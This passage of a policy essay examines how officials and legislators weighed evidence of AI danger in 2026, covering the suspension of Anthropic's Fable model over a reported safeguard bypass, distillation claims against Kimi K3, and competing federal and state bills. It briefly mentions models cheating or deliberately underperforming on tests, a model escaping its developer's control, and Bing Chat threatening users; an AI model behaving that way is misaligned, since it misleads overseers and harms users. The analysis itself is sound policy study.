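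They could also have suspended Fable for one day, run the comparison, and continued the suspension only if it revealed a real danger. The average loss would have been about 0.15. Leaving Fable online during that day would have raised it to only about 0.21, assuming that any harm built up evenly. These figures treat the comparison as perfectly reliable. It wouldn't be, because it covers only the reported bypass, but testers could have kept looking for similar ones after Fable returned.

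thezvi, although scathing about the evidence, thought the White House must be able to demand the withdrawal of a model like Fable and deserved some deference in an emergency. He also thought Anthropic should have taken it down when officials asked. A request with an expiry date would have used that deference at much less cost.

### The terms on which the models returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and a US official told Axios that the company believed it had already fixed everything that mattered. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, and the National Security Agency disagreed and asked for more. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in the talks.

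The controls on Fable lasted another four days. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which inconvenienced users even though the vulnerability it addressed had probably not been dangerous. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce false alarms.

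The wider terms may matter more. Lutnick said that Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models," according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic promised to let the government test its most capable models and their safeguards before release, report serious bypasses quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments gave officials better access to evidence about future models. Officials might have got much of that access without a suspension, since Anthropic had been working with them on testing for nearly two years and the executive order of 2 June had just set up a voluntary process.

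Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It has four criteria: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. The bypass Amazon found would apparently score low on the first two. The companies began drafting the scale after the event and have an interest in avoiding another recall, but the first criterion covers what officials most needed to know on 12 June.

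### Security or politics

The administration was in conflict with Anthropic long before Fable. In 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to get favourable regulation (Jones, 2025, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*). In March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let Claude power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* reports that Anthropic sued and called the government's campaign retaliatory.

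This history makes a political motive plausible. So does the order itself, because only Anthropic's models went offline even though Jassy had warned about every company's. A column in Business Standard suggested that the administration may have been strong-arming a company it disliked. According to thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, Ball could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or reflected extreme concern for national security, and called it "simply cartoonish" either way.

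Other facts fit the security explanation better. The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* reports that the quarrel had begun to ease in parts of the government just before the order. Bessent had been leading the response to Mythos since the spring because he feared for the financial system. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company. OpenAI had no part in the Pentagon dispute, yet on 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request (Kahn, 2026).

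OpenAI's case is the most informative of these, but it came two weeks after the order. By then, officials had a reason to treat the two companies alike, even if they had not meant to at first. OpenAI also agreed to a request, while Anthropic had refused one, so the harsher treatment of Anthropic doesn't by itself prove hostility.

The security concern was probably sincere, and hostility probably made a blunt response easier to choose. An official who distrusts a company will give less weight to its assurance that a bypass is trivial, and may care less about how much a suspension harms it. Haste explains the ban on British and Canadian researchers better than either motive does, because the ban didn't protect the United States from its adversaries or punish Anthropic in any useful way. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy expert at the University of California, told Reuters that the order was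 "not well thought-out."

### Kimi K3 and the dispute over copying

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was close to the best American models. Within about a week, the Trump administration was debating how to respond. Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Chinese developers of "stealing" through distillation, training a model on another model's answers to copy some of its abilities. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that the government was considering putting Moonshot on the entity list, a trade blacklist.

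K3's test scores were strong evidence that Moonshot could build a good model but almost no evidence of how it had done so, since a copied model and an original one can get the same score. Nobody outside the companies knew how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own research.

The choice of remedy depends on how much time copying saved Moonshot. If it saved a year, preventing copying would delay the next model by about a year, but if it saved only a month, the delay would hardly be worth a trade dispute. The time saved matters much less for judging the danger, because a copied model can help a hacker just as well as one developed independently. Officials who talked mainly about theft were therefore concentrating on a question that had little bearing on security.

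A listing would be formally reversible, but Transformer doubts it would achieve much. It would discourage American companies from using K3 and might hurt Moonshot's business enough to change its behaviour. But Chinese developers tend to publish their models' weights, and no sanction can recall copies people have already downloaded.

Transformer prefers tighter controls on chips. Kratsios said that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or rented remotely in Thailand. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told his investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. His comments leaked, so he probably did not mean them to influence American policy, although a chief executive has reasons to blame slow progress on a shortage. If chips contributed more to K3's success than copying did, a sanction for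 copying would not address the main cause.

The government could have learned more before deciding. Anthropic and OpenAI can search their records for accounts that sent huge numbers of systematic questions, and officials could have asked to see the results. Those would show how much copying took place but not how much it helped. To estimate that, researchers could train two small models, one with American models' answers and one without, and compare them. Waiting for this evidence would not have made K3 more dangerous, because Moonshot had already released it.

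Ball predicted that the administration would decide its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese models with public weights. Sacks replied that using regulatory uncertainty as a competitive weapon was unacceptable, and that the leading American developers wanted the government to eliminate their open competitors. Ball said he was predicting the strategy, not recommending it. The tactic would require almost nothing from the government, but the government would learn nothing from it, and it would discourage harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

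### What officials learn from developers

Anthropic's warnings helped make the June order possible. For two months, the company had told officials that an unrestricted Mythos was too dangerous for the public and that Fable was safe because of its safeguards. A report of a weakness in those safeguards would alarm anyone who believed this. Anthropic then had to persuade the same officials that this particular weakness didn't matter. Both claims could be true, but an official without technical staff had no good way to check either.

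The US government has few such staff. thezvi describes CAISI as a $15 million pilot programme, which is far smaller than the companies it tests. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Anthropic says the US government and AISI helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the evidence that led the administration to act came from Amazon.

Outsiders still know CAISI's opinion mostly at second hand. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong." The official who spoke to Axios said CAISI had found the first round of changes inadequate. Both accounts could be true, since CAISI could have thought the safeguards were strong in general and still wanted this vulnerability fixed, but each comes from one side of the dispute. If the old safeguards were as strong as Anthropic says,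 CAISI's testers could have told Lutnick so before he signed the letter.

Dependence on developers can also make officials too relaxed. AISI's April results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. When AISI tested a newer version in May, it completed the attack in 6 of 10. That difference could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A government that relied on the April results would have underestimated the model, even though no one had misled it.

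Ball's network of private inspectors would give officials a second opinion. But inspectors such as METR currently need a company's permission to examine its models, and Anthropic's new commitments to the government are also voluntary. Neither arrangement lets officials insist on testing the version a company plans to release, or find out when that version has changed.

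## How much evidence legislators require before they act

The Commerce Department could restrict Fable 5 within a day because it relied on existing laws. Writing a new law takes months or years, and legislators must first agree that the danger justifies one. The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, calls their problem the evidence dilemma. Measures that legislators adopt early on weak evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden jump in capabilities could make the harm impossible to prevent.

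### The case for a high standard of proof

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors made the best-known case for caution about new laws in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. AI brings benefits as well as risks, so a badly designed law does harm.
2. Experts don't agree on how serious the risks are.
3. Policy should address marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines.
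4. The more a policy commits society to a course of action, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

They concluded that researchers should list the risks, measure the marginal ones and draw up policies to suit different circumstances.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is also true, but disagreement among experts is no reason to think the expected harm is small. Marginal risk is the right quantity to measure, but comparing each new model only with the one before it can be misleading. If each of ten successive models makes an attacker 10% more capable, the attacker ends up about 2.6 times as capable, even though no single release looks alarming.

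The fourth premise accounts for a measure's cost but not for the size of the possible harm, which matters just as much in deciding how likely the harm must be before legislators should act. Waiting until the danger is more likely than not is the right standard only if the harm would be at most twice the cost of the law, so it is far too high a standard for a catastrophe.

Bommasani's later work shows that he doesn't want legislators to wait for casualties. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count observed harms as evidence, but also predictions, simulations, historical cases and adversarial tests. They also recommend policies that generate evidence, such as disclosure rules and incident reporting.

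### Why some dangers leave little evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof systematically neglects risks that are hard to document. Companies choose what to reveal. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and many of them have received money from the technology industry. There is also no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens.

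A lack of documented harm is weak reassurance when outsiders would be unlikely to document the harm. Suppose legislators think there is a 10% chance that a type of AI misuse is already happening, and that outsiders would have documented it only 20% of the time. Finding no reports should lower their estimate only to about 8%. If they reject a reporting law because nobody has documented the problem, they will probably still lack evidence a year later.

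Casper and colleagues also point out that the 2024 article didn't list the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. This is a reason to give less weight to the article's judgement of how strong the evidence is, but readers can check its reasoning for themselves. The critics aren't neutral either, since one of them, Krueger, has called for an indefinite moratorium on AI development.

Casper and Bommasani disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and his co-authors propose 15 regulatory goals for finding and studying risks, and many of these goals would suit Bommasani's evidence-generating approach. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to impose licences, bans and other burdensome measures while the evidence is still being gathered.

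### What tobacco and other cases can teach

Casper and his co-authors compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", a year after the US Surgeon General had reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Legislators had nothing comparable on AI catastrophes in 2024. The tobacco comparison is a good reason to suspect the motives of companies that ask for delay, but it doesn't show that the danger is real.

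Climate change is a closer match to frontier AI, because most of the damage was still to come when sceptics called for more research around 1990. Waiting to observe the damage meant waiting until much of it was unavoidable. But scientists already had good reason, from physics, to expect warming, while no theory of similar quality predicts what a more capable AI model will do.

These cases are also a biased sample, because in all of them the danger turned out to be real. Saccharin is a counterexample. American regulators proposed banning the sweetener in 1977 after it caused bladder tumours in rats, but Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label while research continued. Scientists later found that the effect in rats probably did not apply to humans, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

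Congress had also chosen a warning label for cigarettes in 1965. A label was a sensible response to the weak evidence on saccharin, but the strong evidence on tobacco justified much more. The 1965 law also stopped states from requiring stronger warnings on the packets, which made Congress's underreaction harder to correct.

The 1986 Challenger disaster illustrates a different mistake. Challenger had completed nine successful missions before it exploded, and Casper and colleagues argue that this record encouraged people to neglect warnings. A shuttle that failed on one launch in ten would still have a 39% chance of completing nine in a row, compared with 91% for one that failed on one in 100. Nine successes should therefore have cut the odds of the higher failure rate, relative to the lower one, by a little more than half. Engineers had also found damaged seals after earlier flights, but managers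 gave this evidence too little weight.

### Computing power as a proxy for danger

Legislators can choose which AI models to regulate using something easier to measure than how dangerous a model is. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophe and be able to shut the models down.

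Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, saying that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also objected that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, which would make size an unreliable proxy for danger. This second objection would apply even if everyone agreed that AI could be catastrophic.

A big advantage of measuring training compute instead of testing capabilities is that a model can't deliberately lower the result. But the measure quickly becomes outdated. In *A Moving Target*, written after the US Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, Leicht notes that developers had begun to improve models by giving them more computing power during use. He thinks SB 1047's thresholds would already have had difficulty identifying the most advanced models. In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds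 imperfect but necessary, and recommend that governments be able to change both a threshold's value and what it measures.

The EU AI Act deals with some of this unreliability by treating training compute as a rebuttable proxy for risk. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing a systemic risk. Crossing the threshold therefore requires the developer to make its case first, without settling whether the model is dangerous.

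Developers of these models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test a model and have it restricted or recalled. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission, which can then evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can ask for further safeguards without proof of harm.

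### Laws that make companies disclose more

After the veto, California tried to collect the missing evidence. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by giving future legislators better information.

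*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The resulting law is much weaker. It lets the state penalise a company for failing to report a danger, but not withdraw the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with SB 53's wording, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*, but New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* contrasts Illinois, which passed SB 315 in 2026, with Congress, which remained deadlocked. SB 315 adds annual independent audits of compliance, but these don't begin until 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

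Disclosure laws are limited because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and a report alone doesn't stop anything. Miranda Bogen, who once led work on responsible AI at Meta, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

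### The proposals of late 2026

Congress changed direction quickly in the second half of 2026. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft that combined reporting duties, outside audits and penalties, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years. By early December, Congress had three stronger proposals, none of which would override stricter state laws. The Hugging Face break-in, METR's report on Anthropic and a large Democratic victory in the midterm elections all happened in between.

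*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a House draft from two Democrats and a Republican. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Other proposals set different conditions for intervention.

| Proposal | What would allow intervention | Who decides | When it would apply |
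|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evidence that a model is dangerous | Commerce Department | After passage |
| MONITOR Act | No evidence of danger needed, since every advanced model needs approval | Commerce Department | After passage |
| SAFE AI Act: emergency orders | A "serious and immediate danger" | Commerce Secretary | Almost immediately after passage |
| SAFE AI Act: most other powers | Failure to meet federal safety standards, or unacceptable danger | Commerce Department | 18 months later |
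| American AI Security Act | Problems found in a security review before release | National Security Agency | After passage |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, near-term risk of very serious harm | Federal judge | After passage |
| California's recommendations | An imminent catastrophe | State government | 2027 at the earliest |

The quoted standard for emergency orders comes from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Anthropic's standard is more precise. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), there must be a risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm points out that no disclosed incident has done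 that much harm, but the bill would allow intervention before the harm happened.

Neither standard specifies how probable the harm must be. This matters less under the MONITOR Act, where the developer needs permission to release its model, than under Anthropic's draft, where the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge to block a release. The flagged model in the earlier examples is 31% likely to have crossed a capability threshold. If the judge required the danger to be more likely than not, the developer could release that model at an expected loss of 6.2 units, even though the loss from restricting it would be only 1 unit. A licensing regulator could make the opposite mistake. After a clean test, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 2.7%, which is low enough to justify release, but a regulator who demanded proof of safety would refuse permission.

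When the evidence is ambiguous, the outcome depends largely on who has to prove their case. Under the American AI Security Act, it would also depend on whether the government finishes its review in time. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. The deadline would protect developers from endless reviews, but it would be dangerous if the agency had too few staff to finish difficult reviews on time.

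Anticipating conditional rules like these, Leicht argued that a vague condition leaves companies unsure when a law applies, while a specific one gives them a test to manipulate. "Serious and immediate danger" is vague, and a fixed benchmark score would be open to manipulation because models can cheat or underperform. No draft avoids both problems, but a vague standard is easier to accept for a short emergency order that a court can review than for a permanent ban.

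### Limits on AI that builds AI

Several proposals also address recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors with little human help. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised FRONTIER Act treats it as a new category of catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act goes further and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, or the resources it uses to develop them, and require meaningful human oversight.

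A limit on the rate of improvement would be hard to enforce. Suppose the law allowed progress at up to twice the old rate. Estimates of Anthropic's progress ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the method, so the company could cite an estimate below the limit and the regulator could cite one above it.

California's recommendations instead return to computing power. The state unveiled them on 18 November, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could cap the computing power a company devotes to having AI do AI research. An inspector can measure computing power more easily than research progress. But more efficient methods could speed up research under the same cap, and companies might relabel the work.

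Dario Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, includes a simpler option, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Legislators could require the wait without proof that a model is dangerous, and testers would have time to look for dangers. The wait helps only if testers can learn enough before it ends. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think any slowdown is too little and have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI.

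### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, so it took effect much faster than any bill. The Associated Press reported in September that six technology companies had signed it and that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then gave developers until 31 December to hire their auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

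In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November and presents them as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. METR and Apollo Research are two of the four. They can examine unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, so the evidence they produce should be much better than a company's own summary.

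The assessors still don't have the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says none of them can read internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The accord has produced evidence quickly, but no public authority is required to act on that evidence.

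### Whether legislators respond to danger or to attention

Legislators may be responding to public interest in AI more than to evidence of danger. A statistical analysis of 2015 to 2025 examined this using worldwide news coverage from the GDELT database, Google search data and a hand-coded list of regulatory events. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, regulatory events concerning AI rose from about two a year to 12.

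Searches for AI peaked in the same period, and news coverage was at its most positive. If frightening news were the main cause of regulation, coverage should have become more negative. Once the analysis accounted for search interest, the volume of news coverage did not improve its predictions of regulation. Rising search interest predicted more positive coverage later, but coverage did not predict searches, which suggests that journalists were following the public's interest.

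The tests could not establish that attention causes regulation. Laws, public interest and AI capabilities may all have risen together. The only big jump also followed the release of a product that showed everyone new abilities, so a legislator who cared only about danger might have acted at the same time. The average tone of the news is a poor measure of what officials know, because a few expert warnings would barely affect it. Counting regulatory events does not measure how strict they were.

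The events of late 2026 don't settle the question either. The midterm elections followed a summer of serious incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Legislators therefore had reason to support stronger bills whether they wanted to prevent a catastrophe or to be re-elected. A better test would compare places where the same danger received different amounts of publicity.

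If legislators respond more to public attention than to danger, they will tend to underreact to warnings that get little publicity and may overreact to famous incidents. Disclosure rules would then help less than their supporters hope, because a report that few people read would rarely lead to a law.

### Is slow law an underreaction?

The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect 51 months later. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT only four months after the chatbot's release, because it could use an existing law. Regulators can act faster with existing powers, but those powers may be poorly suited to the problem, as the order against Fable 5 showed.

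Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay before most of the SAFE AI Act applies to be its biggest problem. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will increase by a factor of roughly 6 to 23 over that period. Danger may not grow at the same rate, but standards based on today's models could be out of date before anyone has to follow them.

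Making regulation legitimate involves some delay, because regulators have to hire experts and consult the people affected, and companies need time to comply. Fast executive action often skips these steps. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) complains that almost nobody knew what was in the framework the government used to evaluate frontier models. A campaign group had to sue for records. Citizens who can't read such a framework can't judge whether it requires too much evidence or too little.

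But part of the delay comes from the number of votes a bill needs. A federal bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats from January. Even if they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to pass it, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by President Trump. Wiblin also cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Such polls don't show which rules people want, but public doubt isn't the main obstacle.

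States can act sooner, and Hashim and colleagues think they are the best hope for fast action. California's incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to start working with the legislature on the November recommendations in January. State action has its own legitimacy problem, because Californians would be choosing rules for companies whose models affect everyone.

Whether slow legislation is an underreaction therefore depends on the measure. Licensing and limits on research could do a lot of harm if legislators got them wrong, so a year of argument may be worthwhile. Incident reporting and access for testers are much less burdensome, and both sides of the evidence debate support them. Congress had required neither by early December, more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in. California's disclosure law makes that gap less serious, but it doesn't let anyone stop a dangerous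 model. A narrow emergency power, with a published reason, an expiry date and quick court review, would allow that without requiring legislators to agree first on how likely a catastrophe is.
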